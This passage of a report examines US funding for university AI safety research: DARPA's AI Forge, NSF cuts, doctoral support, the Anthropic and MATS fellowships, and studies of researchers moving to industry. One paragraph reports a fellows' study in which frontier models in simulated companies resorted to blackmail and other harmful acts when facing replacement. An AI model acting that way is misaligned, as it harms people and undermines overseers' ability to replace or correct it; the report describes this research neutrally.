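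The programme now lists 129 participating institutions. They include 12 of the 15 that won money in the first round of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, so most of the older programme's universities can apply to the new one. The list does not include Princeton or Stanford, whose AI safety centre was the largest university group in McAleese's headcount.

GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a guide by the company that runs the programme's online platform, explains how a university gets funded:

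1. Riverside Research, the nonprofit that administers the programme, posts a call for proposals, with a new one expected about every six months.
2. Each university may submit one five-page proposal addressing one challenge.
3. The programme's Governing Council invites some of the teams to present their ideas at a Pitch Day.
4. The council chooses the winners, and Riverside negotiates a subcontract with each university.
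5. The team works for 12 months and then demonstrates its results to the council.

In June DARPA expected projects to cost between $750,000 and $3 million, or more. For the first cycle, Riverside capped each project's budget at $1.5 million, including salaries and university overhead. The cap does not cover cloud computing, and researchers estimate their computing needs separately. They can spend the money on students' stipends and tuition, postdocs' salaries, professors' time and travel.

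Only US citizens and permanent residents can lead or co-lead a project. Other foreign researchers can take part if the government approves them, and even permanent residents have to submit a justification form. These rules may slow recruitment in computer science, where a large share of doctoral students in the US come from abroad. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems had no such citizenship rule.

### What the companies give and get

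Frontier companies helped choose the 15 challenges, and they sit on the programme's Scientific Advisory Board. *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026), a set of slides by the DARPA official who manages AI Forge, shows a Governing Council led by DARPA, with NSF as co-lead. The slides also list project selection, company liaisons and credits for using frontier models among the things participants exchange. The council has the final say, but it is unclear how much weight it gives the companies' advice.

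The companies could gain a lot. On its programme page, DARPA tells them they can draw on "the nation's top university talent" and help shape how the government verifies AI systems. Marge's slides list early software releases, intellectual property and a "talent pool" as further benefits of the forum, though some of these may also be for government agencies. DARPA also told universities that it might show their June responses to the companies' national security representatives.

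The intellectual property rules are fairly generous to the public. DARPA wants the forum's members to share whatever the projects produce, preferably under an open-source licence, and it told universities not to respond if they could not accept this. Competing companies, nonprofit evaluators and students may therefore all use a professor's interpretability tool for free. Universities give up the chance to sell exclusive licences, which probably matters less in AI safety than in drug research.

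All projects must also be fundamental research. In American government contracting, this means research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, not work whose results the government or a company restricts. A professor should therefore be free to publish, although the subcontract could add conditions and some projects may use sensitive data that the professor can't release.

As of autumn 2026, AI Forge had closed its first cycle without listing any awards. GovSignals' guide listed no active projects or published results. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* shows that the programme had already revised its research agenda for the second cycle. The agenda now has nine challenges in four groups. The new group, assurance, includes checking scientific results from AI systems that know more than human experts. Riverside may have signed subcontracts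 that the platform does not show, but AI Forge had not visibly replaced any of the older programme's grants.

### How independent the researchers are

The two programmes differ on most of the things that make research independent.

| | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | AI Forge |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Researchers choose, within a broad call | Researchers choose, within challenges set by agencies and companies |
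| Access | Researchers use systems they can build or obtain themselves | Companies control access to their frontier models |
| Publication | Researchers decide | Researchers probably decide |
| Money | Taxpayers and charities | Taxpayers, probably with some model credits from companies |

The programmes differ most in how freely a professor can choose the research question. A professor applying to Safe Learning-Enabled Systems could pick any system and any precise notion of safety. At AI Forge, the professor has to fit an idea to one of the published challenges, then persuade the university to submit it as its only entry for that cycle. Neither DARPA nor Marge mentions universities among the participants in the workshop that set the original challenges.

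DARPA describes the research as "pre-competitive", meaning that rival companies can share it because it gives none of them an advantage. That probably rules out some of the most useful outside scrutiny. If a professor showed that one company's model failed to meet the company's own safety claims, the result would embarrass that company and help its competitors. Still, the programme could produce open tools that others could use for such a study. A good method for tracing failures without seeing inside a model would help an outside investigator with only limited access.

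AI Forge may give researchers better access to models and computing, even though it makes them more dependent on companies. An NSF grant under the older programme did not include the right to use a company's models, so a professor was independent of the companies partly because they provided nothing. AI Forge offers credits for frontier models and large amounts of cloud computing, which few university groups could afford.

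Credits, however, only let a researcher send requests to a model and study its answers, much as a paying customer can. To study what happens inside the model, a researcher needs its trained parameters, which a company can decline to share. An interpretability group in AI Forge might therefore end up working on open-weight models, as it could have done with an ordinary NSF grant.

The charity Open Philanthropy had less influence over Safe Learning-Enabled Systems than its funding might suggest. It had strong views about which AI risks mattered most and presumably influenced the programme's aims, but its staff had no vote on individual proposals, and most of the funded projects were not closely related to its usual focus on advanced AI. AI Forge's winners will face more continuous pressure to satisfy their funder, since a team that wants to continue after 12 months will need to win again.

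### Whether the money disappeared

NSF is putting its name and staff into AI Forge, a new programme on interpretability and control, so public money for safety has not simply disappeared. These subjects are closer to alignment researchers' concerns than most of the projects NSF funded in 2023. The case that funding has changed form is also stronger within NSF than for the government as a whole. CISE ran the older programme, whereas NSF's part in AI Forge belongs to its Technology, Innovation and Partnerships directorate, which gained money in 2026 while CISE lost it.

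DARPA was funding this kind of research long before the cuts, so not every defence grant for AI safety replaces a civilian one. The agency spent more than $2 billion on AI for national security from 2018 under a campaign called AI Next, and followed it with an initiative on trustworthy AI, according to DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security*.

The two programmes could turn out to provide similar amounts of money. DARPA expects to make "several" AI Forge awards a year. Six awards at the first cycle's cap of $1.5 million would total $9 million, compared with the $10 million a year that NSF planned for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. The free computing would be extra, and later projects could be larger. But AI Forge has no listed awards, so this comparison is hypothetical. Two and a half years also passed between the last deadline for Safe Learning-Enabled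 Systems and the launch of AI Forge. During that time, safety researchers could apply to NSF's general computing programmes, but they had to compete with everyone else in computer science.

Getting an AI Forge award may also be hard. If half of the 129 universities applied in each of two cycles a year, and the council made six awards a year, about 5% of applications would succeed. That is lower than the 7% success rate NSF forecast for research grants under the president's 2027 request, although AI Forge's five-page proposal takes less time to write.

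Even if the amounts were equal, the two programmes would pay for different things. An $800,000 grant over three years comes to about $267,000 a year, enough to support perhaps two or three doctoral students through the middle years of their degrees. An AI Forge project can spend more than five times as much in a year, but a professor cannot safely promise a new student five years of support from it. The money is better suited to postdocs or to students whose funding is already secure, so a university could win several such awards without admitting any more doctoral students.

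The change also affects what kind of safety research universities can do. Most of the first 11 NSF projects dealt with physical systems or general learning methods. Some of the researchers could adapt their work to AI Forge, especially if they study how systems behave in unfamiliar conditions, but a group developing safer power grids would probably struggle to fit its work to the programme's challenges. Defence against attackers was outside the older programme's scope but made up a third of AI Forge's original agenda.

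AI Forge could move researchers into companies even while spending public money, which complicates the claim that shrinking public funding drives them there. DARPA wants a "more robust exchange of talent" among universities, companies and government. A doctoral student who spends a year using a company's models and talking to its staff will learn a great deal and also meet people who can offer a job at several times a postdoc's salary.

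## Doctoral places and the fellowships run by companies and nonprofits

Most university researchers begin with a doctorate, which usually takes five or six years in American computer science. Someone finishing a bachelor's degree who wants to work on AI safety can apply for one, or for a fellowship of three or four months at a company or nonprofit, which may lead straight to a safety job. Cuts to public funding affect the number of doctoral places, but they are not why the fellowships exist. MATS, the largest nonprofit programme, was already training researchers in 2022, and Anthropic took its first fellows in early 2025.

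### Who pays for a doctorate

Some doctoral students win their own fellowships instead of relying on a professor's grant or paid teaching. The best-known public fellowship is NSF's Graduate Research Fellowship Program, which pays $37,000 a year for three years within a five-year period, according to the University of Maryland's *Nine CS Terps Awarded 2026 National Science Foundation Graduate Research Fellowships* (2026). The award goes to the student rather than to a professor's project, so the student has unusual freedom to choose a supervisor and a research question.

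In 2025 NSF briefly cut the number of new fellowships to 1,000, about half the previous number. A year later it offered a record 2,599, with AI and quantum science among the fields that gained most, according to Scientific American's *NSF awards record number of coveted Ph.D. fellowships in surprise move*. NSF's announcement, reposted in EPSCoR/IDeA Foundation's *NSF announces 2026 Graduate Research Fellowship Program awards*, says that NSF made 2,500 awards from nearly 14,000 applicants, a success rate of about 18%. The totals probably differ because some people turn down their offers.

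The programme's budget was falling at the same time. The Council of Graduate Schools' *FY2027 Budget and Appropriations Table* (2026) lists $433 million for 2025, $285 million for 2026 and a request of $246.5 million for 2027. The University of Arkansas' *Nine U of A Students Earn Prestigious NSF Graduate Research Fellowships* values nine awards at $1,431,000, or $159,000 each. That is $53,000 a year for three years, of which $16,000 a year is presumably for tuition and fees. At that cost, $285 million a year would support about 1,800 new fellows annually, and $246.5 million about 1,550. NSF therefore can't fund a class the size of 2026's every year without finding money elsewhere.

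In its 2027 request, NSF says it will ask companies that would benefit from students doing "sponsored research apprenticeships" to share the cost of fellowships. NSF already runs research centres with industry, where more than 2,000 students a year work on questions that interest the member companies. About 30% of those students take jobs with a member company when they finish. A fellowship on this model would still pay for a doctorate, but the student would have less freedom to choose a research question, and a company would get an early chance to recruit the student.

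NSF estimates that the 2027 request would let it support 13,000 graduate students, down from 40,200 in 2025, and 1,000 postdocs, down from 4,500. Congress is unlikely to enact the request, and NSF supports only about 4% of American graduate students in science and engineering. Its share of doctoral students must be higher, because most master's students pay for themselves. If all 40,200 were doctoral students, they would be about 13% of the 312,000 in science, engineering and health, and ending support for 27,200 of them would affect about 9% of the total. The proportion in computing could be larger, since NSF is the main federal funder there.

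Most of these students depend on a professor's grant. In 2025 NSF expected its average research grant to be worth $192,400 a year for three years. Arkansas's figure of $53,000 a year per student suggests that such a grant could support three or four students, but the university also takes overhead. Suppose it charges 50% on everything except tuition, a fairly typical arrangement. Each student then costs:

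| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Stipend | $37,000 |
| Tuition and fees | $16,000 |
| Overhead on the stipend | $18,500 |
| Total | $71,500 |

Two students cost $143,000. That leaves $49,400 of the grant, or about $33,000 after overhead, for computing, travel and the professor's summer salary. Three students would cost $214,500, which is more than the grant. An average grant therefore supports two doctoral students for about half of their degrees, and the professor has to win another grant to fund the rest.

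Under the 2027 request, the average grant would rise to $218,800, just enough for a third student if the professor spent almost nothing on anything else. But with 2,100 new grants instead of 5,800, a year's awards would support 6,300 students rather than 11,600.

### Why computing enrolment fell

Computing enrolment has fallen by much more than NSF's cuts could explain. Graduate enrolment in computer and information science fell 10.4% in autumn 2026, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). The National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* reported a 14.0% fall the year before. The combined fall is 23%. *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (Business Standard, October 2026) put the two-year loss at 27%, based on the Clearinghouse's October data. The figures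 probably differ because the October release covers only institutions that reported in every year it compares.

Undergraduate computing enrolment at four-year institutions also fell, by 12.4%, and hardly any undergraduates rely on research grants to pay for their degrees. Graduate enrolment in health subjects rose 2.0% in the same autumn. This suggests that students are avoiding computing in particular, most likely because they doubt it will get them a job. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) cites uncertainty about AI's effect on technology careers, along with the cost of degrees and new limits on federal graduate loans. Some students have also moved to related subjects. Nearly 80,000 students were studying data science or data analytics by autumn 2025, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *Changing Landscape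 of Postsecondary Education*.

The computing figures combine master's and doctoral students. Across all subjects in autumn 2026, master's enrolment fell 3.7% while doctoral enrolment fell 0.5%, so most of the fall in computing was probably among master's students.

Visas explain much of the fall in master's enrolment. *First-Time, Full-Time Enrollment in Master’s and Doctoral Programs Declined* (2026), from NSF's statistical agency, NCSES, reports that the number of full-time master's students on temporary visas in science, engineering and health fell by 26% between 2024 and 2025, from 150,855 to 112,205, while the number of US citizens and permanent residents rose by 8%. The number of new master's students on visas had already fallen by 22% in 2024, before the Trump administration took office. In 2025 the State Department stopped scheduling student visa interviews for about three weeks from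 late May, when many students due to start that autumn needed one. By spring 2026, international graduate enrolment was 4.3% lower than a year earlier, and 9.2% lower at public four-year universities, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *Spring 2026 Enrollment Trends*.

Total doctoral enrolment is slow to reflect changes in admissions. NCSES found that it rose 0.9% in 2025 even though the number of new full-time doctoral students fell 9.9%. The 2023 intake was about 50,000, so a fall of that size means roughly 5,000 fewer new students. That is less than 2% of the total of 312,000, and students already enrolled could offset it by taking longer to finish.

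This drop in new doctoral students is the best evidence that public cuts are reducing the supply of researchers. Universities made their offers for autumn 2025 during the first months of the grant cancellations, when many departments had reason to admit fewer students. Visa problems may also have contributed, though the number of full-time doctoral students on visas rose slightly that year.

A 10% cut in doctoral admissions would remove few places in AI safety. McAleese counted 131 technical safety researchers in universities in 2025. If 100 of them were doctoral students who stay for five years, their groups would admit about 20 a year, and the cut would remove two of those places. If McAleese missed half the field, the cut would remove four. Averages can mislead with groups this small, since a professor who normally admits one student a year will admit either one or none. Still, the fellowships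 train far more people each year than such a cut would turn away.

### Anthropic's fellowship

| | NSF graduate fellowship | Anthropic Fellows Program | MATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Three years of support during a doctorate | Four months | 10 to 12 weeks, with a possible extension of 6 to 12 months |
| Pay | $37,000 a year | $3,850 a week | $6,400 a month, plus housing and meals |
| Computing budget | None | About $15,000 a month | Up to $16,000 a month for technical work |
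| Places | 2,500 in 2026, across all sciences | More than 200 since early 2025 | 120 in summer 2026 |

The pay for MATS is for the cohort that starts in January 2027.

Anthropic's programme began as a pilot for 10 to 15 people. The weekly rate that the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* lists for the university's graduates comes to about $67,000 over four months. NSF's fellowship takes nearly two years to pay that much. Anthropic does not require a doctorate, published papers or experience in machine learning, and it has accepted physicists and mathematicians.

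Anthropic's researchers propose projects that fit the company's priorities, and each fellow picks one and shapes it with a mentor. The aim is a public result, usually a paper, and more than 65% of fellows have published something from their time there. In one project, fellows placed 16 frontier models in simulated companies where they could send emails and read sensitive information. When faced with replacement or a conflict with their goals, models from several developers resorted to harmful acts, including blackmail. Anthropic was evidently willing to let fellows publish findings unflattering to AI companies, but it also chose the list of projects they picked from.

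Fellows mostly work with open-weight models and the same paid access to commercial models that any customer can buy. They see much less of Anthropic's internal work than its permanent safety researchers do. A doctoral student with $15,000 a month for computing could do many of the same projects, though few professors have that much to give a student. The fellowship's main advantages over a university group are therefore its budget and the time experienced mentors give.

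More than 35% of fellows from past cohorts have joined Anthropic full time to work on safety. If 150 people had finished by autumn 2026, that would be over 50 recruits, compared with the 40 technical safety staff McAleese counted at the company in 2025. Anthropic says that many others went to safety jobs elsewhere but does not say what types of employer hired them. The proportion it hires is close to the 30% at NSF's industry research centres, but students there leave with a doctorate or another degree.

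Anthropic also recruits people who already have doctorates. Its job advertisement *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, for researchers in philosophy, law, economics and similar fields, offers $100,000 to $167,000 for four months. These fellows get internal evaluation tools, but much of their work is improving Claude's reasoning about their subjects, which is not obviously safety research. A separate residency offers professors and senior engineers pay equivalent to $350,000 to $500,000 a year.

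### MATS

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is a nonprofit that matches trainees with mentors at companies, nonprofits and government institutes. It now runs three cohorts a year. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes the largest cohort so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The summer fellows each had $12,000 for computing over 12 weeks, while technical fellows starting in January 2027 can spend up to that much in about three weeks.

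MATS says that about 2,200 people applied for summer 2026 and about 120 (5.5%) received offers. A language model first screened out the weakest applications and then helped to score the rest. For experimental research, the top 600 or so then applied to individual mentors. MATS welcomes people with no background in machine learning, but its formula multiplied an applicant's research score by 0.6 if their experience was far from the projects they wanted. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* compares the projects offered by MATS and three similar programmes, and mentions several months of mostly unsuccessful applications for safety research jobs.

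Mentors differ in how much they let fellows choose. In one cybersecurity group, the mentors assign the direction and fellows decide how to pursue it. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of trustworthy AI, discusses possible topics with his fellows and aims to settle on one by the second week. In the group that includes Anthropic's alignment researchers, dozens of people from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood and elsewhere present projects at the start. Fellows have about a week to try out ideas before stating their preferences, and whoever proposed a project then becomes its main decision-maker.

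A fellow can therefore be financially independent of a company but still work on a question that one of its employees chose. Fellows still have more freedom than company employees, because other mentors are available, including some at the UK AI Security Institute. Fellows who do well can apply for 6 to 12 more months of funding, and about 80% of applicants in recent cohorts received it.

MATS can sponsor J-1 visas for fellows who need to come to the United States. NSF's graduate fellowships are open only to US citizens, nationals and permanent residents, so MATS is one of the few routes into American safety research for a foreign graduate without a funded doctoral place.

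There is plenty of evidence on what MATS alumni do next, but it is weak. MATS says that 80% of those who finished before 2025 work directly on AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded active start-ups in the field. These figures do not separate jobs at companies such as OpenAI from jobs at nonprofits such as METR. A 2025 alumni survey covered employers, but its categories overlap too much to be of use here. It put 94% of the latest cohort at safety organisations and 100% at frontier companies. The survey was also voluntary, and MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply.

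In an earlier review, MATS followed a small group who had stayed on after the spring 2024 programme. By that December, 33% were doing independent research, 22% were working towards a doctorate, 17% had not found a job and only 6% were at technical safety organisations. Most had hoped to join a frontier company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone doing so. Companies have since become much keener to hire, and according to the page for summer 2026, fellows in the group with Anthropic's researchers often end up at Anthropic, Redwood or OpenAI.

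Some alumni leave safety research. Of the fellows who finished before winter 2023–24, three told MATS that they were working on AI capabilities, meaning what models can do. Two were helping to train Anthropic's base models, one alongside alignment work. The number is small, but people who learn to run experiments on language models can easily use the same skills to make the models more powerful.

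### What a few months can teach

When MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them, the most common answer was better research skills, with 32 mentions, followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). MATS wrote in its summary that connections and credentials mattered more than skills, which is true if the last three answers are counted together.

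A fellowship is long enough to learn how to run an experiment and write it up under close supervision. It gives much less practice in choosing what to study, because the fellow usually starts from a mentor's idea and has only weeks to test it. A doctoral student can spend a year on the wrong question and still have time to find a better one. Practice in choosing questions matters most for outside scrutiny, where a researcher may have to notice a problem that isn't on any company's research agenda.

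Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an Anthropic scientist, questions whether there is time for a doctorate. In a talk at Stanford in June 2026, reported in Huxiu's *Anthropic科学家：如果AGI三年内到来，读博士还有意义吗？* (2026), he argued that AI as capable as people could arrive within three years. A single prompt to a new model might then overtake a result that took a researcher two years, so he considers the path from doctorate to tenure riskier than it looks. He recommends fields that benefit as models improve, including interpretability and safety.

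Phillip Isola, a professor at MIT, makes the opposite case in *On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI* (2026). He argues that people who work in public may have more influence on the future than those who work in secret at a company. He also thinks a doctorate suits a changing field, because the student's job is to look for the frontier of knowledge and can change as the frontier moves. Isola and Sohl-Dickstein both work for employers that want to recruit the people they are advising. Isola's second point is stronger for a student with a portable fellowship than for one on a three-year grant with fixed aims. Sohl-Dickstein's argument depends on his forecast, and if he is right, either choice may look odd by the time a student who starts in 2027 graduates.

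The choice is not always final, since some MATS fellows go on to a doctorate and some doctoral students take a few months out for a fellowship. Nonprofits can help students who are already enrolled, but they don't necessarily pay for the doctoral place. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* offers $7,000 a year for conferences and computing, but this year it includes no tuition or living stipend. A student whose department has lost its grants would need much more money.

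Cuts to public grants probably add only a few applicants to these fellowships, people who would have accepted a doctoral place but do not get one. Some of them will be good enough to win a fellowship instead, and perhaps a third of those who go to Anthropic will stay there. The larger effect on universities may come in the 2030s. Hardly anyone becomes a professor of computer science without a doctorate, so fewer people would then be qualified to start safety groups and train students.

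## Tracking 42,000 AI researchers between universities and companies

Doctoral places and fellowships affect who enters AI research, but the claim that public cuts push safety research into companies is also about whether researchers already at universities leave. Three recent studies measure how often AI researchers move from universities to companies, what they earn there and how much they publish afterwards. Almost all of their data predate the 2025 cuts, so they show how strongly companies attracted researchers when public funding was stagnant but not yet cut.

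### Following people who stop publishing

The usual way to track researchers is to read the affiliations on their papers. Someone who published from Stanford in 2015 and from Google in 2017 must have moved in between. This fails for people who stop publishing when they move, because publication records don't show whether someone is doing confidential work at a company or has retired. Researchers who join companies publish much less, so the method loses track of the people this report most needs to follow.

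Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked papers to job records held by the US Census Bureau. The records come from state unemployment insurance and cover more than 95% of private-sector jobs. They give each person's employer and earnings every quarter, whether or not the person publishes.

The hard part is finding the right person, since a paper gives only a name and an institution. For each author, the researchers took three steps:

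1. They searched Census records for people with that name within 50 miles of the institution. A common name could produce many candidates.
2. They found the institution in the Census Bureau's register of employers.
3. They kept the candidate who had a job with that employer within two years of the paper's publication.

They matched 63% of author-paper pairs this way, and at least one author on 81% of papers. This gave them 42,000 AI researchers between 2001 and 2021. Each had published most often in AI or a closely related field, such as computer vision or data science.

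The records omit some doctoral stipends and most consulting income. People also seem to remain in the sample after publishing their first paper, so someone who wrote a single computer vision paper as a student and now builds software for a bank would count as an AI researcher in industry.

### A smaller share of a larger field

The share of AI researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. "Industry" here means any employer outside higher education, including hospitals, banks and nonprofits. A professor who left to join a nonprofit such as Redwood Research would count as moving to industry, although the move might strengthen outside scrutiny of AI companies. This broad definition is a serious limitation for studying AI safety, where nonprofits were the largest employers in McAleese's headcount.

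Universities' share of the AI researchers in the sample fell, but the number they employed roughly tripled, from about 3,800 around 2000 to 12,000 around 2020. Industry's number grew more than sixfold, from 3,500 to 22,500. "Brain drain" is therefore a slightly misleading name, since universities were gaining AI researchers throughout. Some of the universities' growth was in doctoral students and adjunct teachers rather than professors.

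Universities also continued to write most of the papers. Industry's share of AI papers rose only from 27% to 32%, while its share of AI patents rose from 86% to 95%.

### The pay gap

Akcigit and colleagues were the first to directly measure how far pay in universities and companies has diverged. The figures below are annual earnings in 2015 dollars. Each is roughly the lowest pay in its group, so most people in the group earned more.

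| AI researchers | 2001 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry, top 1% | $595,000 | $1,940,000 |
| Universities, top 1% | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| Industry, top 10% | $236,000 | $517,000 |
| Universities, top 10% | $184,000 | $186,000 |

The pay gap between industry and universities at the top 1%, which affects perhaps only 200 people in industry, grew from $294,000 to about $1.5 million a year. The gap at the top 10%, which is more relevant to an established professor, grew from about $53,000 to $332,000. The gap was smaller but still substantial for ordinary researchers. Between 2011 and 2021, men averaged $158,000 in industry and $93,000 at universities, while women averaged $113,000 and $77,000.

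Actual pay at the top was higher than the records show, because they omit unexercised stock options, and it has risen since. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (2026), an essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders in Schneier on Security, mentions a reported offer from Meta of $250 million over four years to one researcher.

Public grants could not close a pay gap of this size, since covering it for one person in the top 1% would take about eight average NSF research grants. But universities may not need to match company pay. Schneier and Sanders cite evidence that industry research jobs that allow publication attract people at salaries about 20% lower than similar jobs that forbid it. Many researchers evidently accept less money for more freedom. But freedom to choose a question is worth little to a professor without a grant to pay for the students and computing power to study it. Losing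 a grant could therefore make a company offer attractive to a professor who had refused it for years.

Akcigit and colleagues link the timing of the changes to advances in technology. Top pay in industry rose sharply after 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won an image recognition contest by a wide margin. Young researchers moved to large, old firms at a higher rate after 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The explanation is plausible because both advances made people who could train large models more valuable to companies, though the timing alone doesn't prove it. NSF's budget did not change much in either year.

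### Who leaves and where they go

The share of university AI researchers who left for industry each year rose from about 2.2% around 2010 to 3.4% in 2021. Most of those who moved were young. In 2021, 6.6% of researchers under 40 left, compared with 1.1% of older researchers. Some of the younger group were probably doctoral students with paid university jobs who left because they had graduated, so the 6.6% figure overstates how often groups lost people they had expected to keep.

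Departures of young researchers fell sharply during the 2008 financial crisis, then more than recovered. Researchers left when companies were hiring, which is what one would expect if the pull of company jobs was the main cause. A recession also hurts university budgets, so if tight budgets were driving people out, departures should have risen or at least held steady.

After 2017, the rate at which researchers under 40 moved to firms at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees rose from 2.6% to 3.8% a year. The rate for all other employers stayed at 2.6%. Part of the rise may be due to how the groups were defined, because Google was founded in 1998 and so joined the older firms in 2018. But if Google's change of group explained the whole rise, the rate for other employers should have fallen, and it did not. OpenAI, founded in 2015, was too young to count among the large, old firms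 throughout the data.

Researchers under 30 mostly went to information companies or to professional and technical services, a category that includes much of the technology industry. Those over 45 were much less likely to join information companies and more likely to work in health care. After 2010, more than half of industry's AI researchers were foreign-born, with the largest groups from China and India. Restrictions on student visas could therefore eventually reduce the supply of researchers to companies as well as to universities.

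Some researchers move only partly, keeping their university job while taking a second one outside higher education. The share of university AI researchers who did this rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021. The true share must be higher because the records miss most consulting. These researchers still teach and supervise students, but their independence from companies depends on what the second employer lets them study and publish.

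### What changes after a move

To measure how a move affects a researcher's work, Akcigit and colleagues compared people who left a university for industry with people who moved from one university to another. Both groups were willing to change jobs, so they are more alike than people who leave and people who stay. The study compared researchers of the same age and field in the same year, using moves between 2004 and 2018. It counted a move to industry only if the person then worked outside higher education for at least four years.

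Three years after moving to industry, researchers were publishing 65% fewer papers a year, obtaining 530% more patents and earning 63% more than expected from the comparison group. Among scientists in all fields, the same kind of move raised earnings by 23%.

The large percentage rise in patents starts from a very low number. Before moving, these researchers averaged 2.1 papers and 0.06 patents a year. Applying the percentages gives about 0.7 papers and 0.4 patents, so a typical mover published over one fewer paper a year and gained roughly one patent every three years. The patent estimate is also very imprecise, with a margin of error from about twice as many patents to 18 times as many, whereas the fall in papers is almost certainly between 57% and 71%.

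Akcigit and colleagues interpret the results as a shift from open science to proprietary innovation. That seems right, but patents capture only a small part of what companies keep to themselves. A safety researcher who finds a flaw in a model before its release may help fix it without producing a paper or a patent. The public would benefit from the fix, but nobody outside the company could check whether it worked.

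Before they moved, the researchers who went to industry earned about 37% less than those who went to another university, and wrote 2.1 papers a year compared with 3.4. The industry group probably included more postdocs. These differences do not undermine the main findings, because the method compares changes rather than levels and the two groups' output had been following similar trends. But the differences suggest that some of the rise in earnings came from leaving a badly paid junior post.

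### What happens when a conference accepts a paper

These comparisons show what follows a move, but they do not explain why people move. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, came closer to identifying a cause by studying the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). ICLR is a leading AI conference and, unusually, publishes rejected papers and their reviewers' scores as well as accepted papers.

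Acceptance depends partly on luck, especially for papers with middling scores. In an experiment at NeurIPS, another leading conference, 60% of the papers accepted in a first review were rejected in a second. An author whose paper is narrowly accepted may therefore be no better than one whose paper is narrowly rejected.

Miserocchi and colleagues used online professional profiles to trace the careers of about 18,000 people who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020. They gave more weight to rejected authors who resembled the accepted ones, until the two groups matched on average in typical review scores, age, education, earlier publications and previous jobs. Then they compared how many in each group went on to work for Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta or Microsoft.

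An accepted paper raised the chance of joining one of these firms by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the next two years. The effect was larger for students and postdocs, reaching 9.4 points in the third year, and was about 2 points for people in more senior academic posts. The matching was imperfect because the accepted papers still had slightly higher average scores, but several other methods gave similar results.

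This is good evidence of pull, because success made people more likely to leave university for a large technology firm. If disappointment were the main reason for leaving, rejected authors would have been more likely to go. The evidence does not rule out push, however. Having a paper rejected is a milder setback than losing a grant, since the paper can go to another conference a few months later, while losing a grant can end a student's funding. The main comparison also covers only six employers, so it would miss a discouraged author who joined a start-up.

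Among students and postdocs, an accepted paper gave men a lasting advantage in getting a job at one of the six firms but did not improve their chance of a tenure-track post, which can lead to a permanent professorship. For women, it raised the chance of a tenure-track post by about 7 percentage points and had no lasting effect on joining the firms. This part of the study included only 728 women, so the estimates are rough. But they fit the Census data, in which women's share of university AI researchers rose from 16% to 29% while their share in industry rose only from 19% to 23%.

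### A thousand missing papers

Miserocchi and colleagues also used a larger sample of 150,000 computer science researchers to compare people who joined one of the six firms with people who took tenure-track jobs. Five years later, the output of those who joined a firm had fallen by 57% relative to that of the tenure-track group. The fall was 46% for AI papers and 65% for other computer science papers. Akcigit and colleagues found a decline of similar size using different records, different employers and a different comparison group, so the result is unlikely to be a quirk of either data set.

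From these figures they estimate that the public loses about 1,050 AI papers a year, plus 1,978 in other areas of computing, because of moves to the six firms. They describe the calculation as rough. The estimate would be too high if researchers publish unusually fast just before a move in order to get hired, since that would exaggerate the later fall. If their output would have kept growing had they stayed, the true loss is larger.

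The calculation also compares each mover with someone who got a tenure-track job, and universities have a limited number of those jobs. When a candidate chooses Google, the department usually hires somebody else, who also writes papers. In 2025, computing departments filled 303 of the 388 assistant professorships they tried to fill, according to the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*. The net loss is therefore probably well below 1,050 AI papers a year, although the replacement may be a weaker researcher than the candidate who declined.

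Within AI, the output of people who joined the firms fell most in core AI and computer vision and least in language processing. Outside AI, some of the largest falls were in security, robotics, databases and the study of how people use computers. Miserocchi and colleagues argue that having fewer security and robotics researchers working in public means less independent checking of whether systems are safe. This inference is reasonable, but they counted all papers, not just those that tested a company's claims, and much academic robotics research doesn't involve checking companies' products.

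The evidence on the quality of movers' papers is less clear. Miserocchi and colleagues found that people who joined the six firms became less likely to publish anything that others cited, but more likely to write AI papers among the most cited tenth. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2025), in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, found that movers' research tended to become less novel and have less impact. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), an earlier study that Jurowetzki also worked on, may help to reconcile these findings. According to Miserocchi and colleagues' summary, it found that citations rose only temporarily after a move, and the measure Miserocchi and colleagues used covers only the three years after a paper appears. Another possible explanation is that the six firms give researchers better resources than the average company does.

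### Young and highly cited researchers

Jurowetzki and colleagues used a public database of papers rather than job records, so they could not follow people who stopped publishing. Their main finding was that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to move to industry, particularly to large technology firms.

According to Schneier and Sanders, the model in that study implies that researchers about five years into their careers whose work was among the most cited were 100 times more likely to move in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. If a typical veteran had a 0.1% chance of moving in a given year, the highly cited young researcher would have a 10% chance, and would still most likely stay. These two groups are extremes, and the much larger group of ordinary young researchers falls somewhere in between.

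Still, losing the most cited young researchers could hurt universities more than one would expect from the overall numbers, because they would otherwise start research groups and supervise students for the next 30 years. A safety group of five can't easily replace the one member who knows how to run experiments on large models.

### Newer figures and moves back

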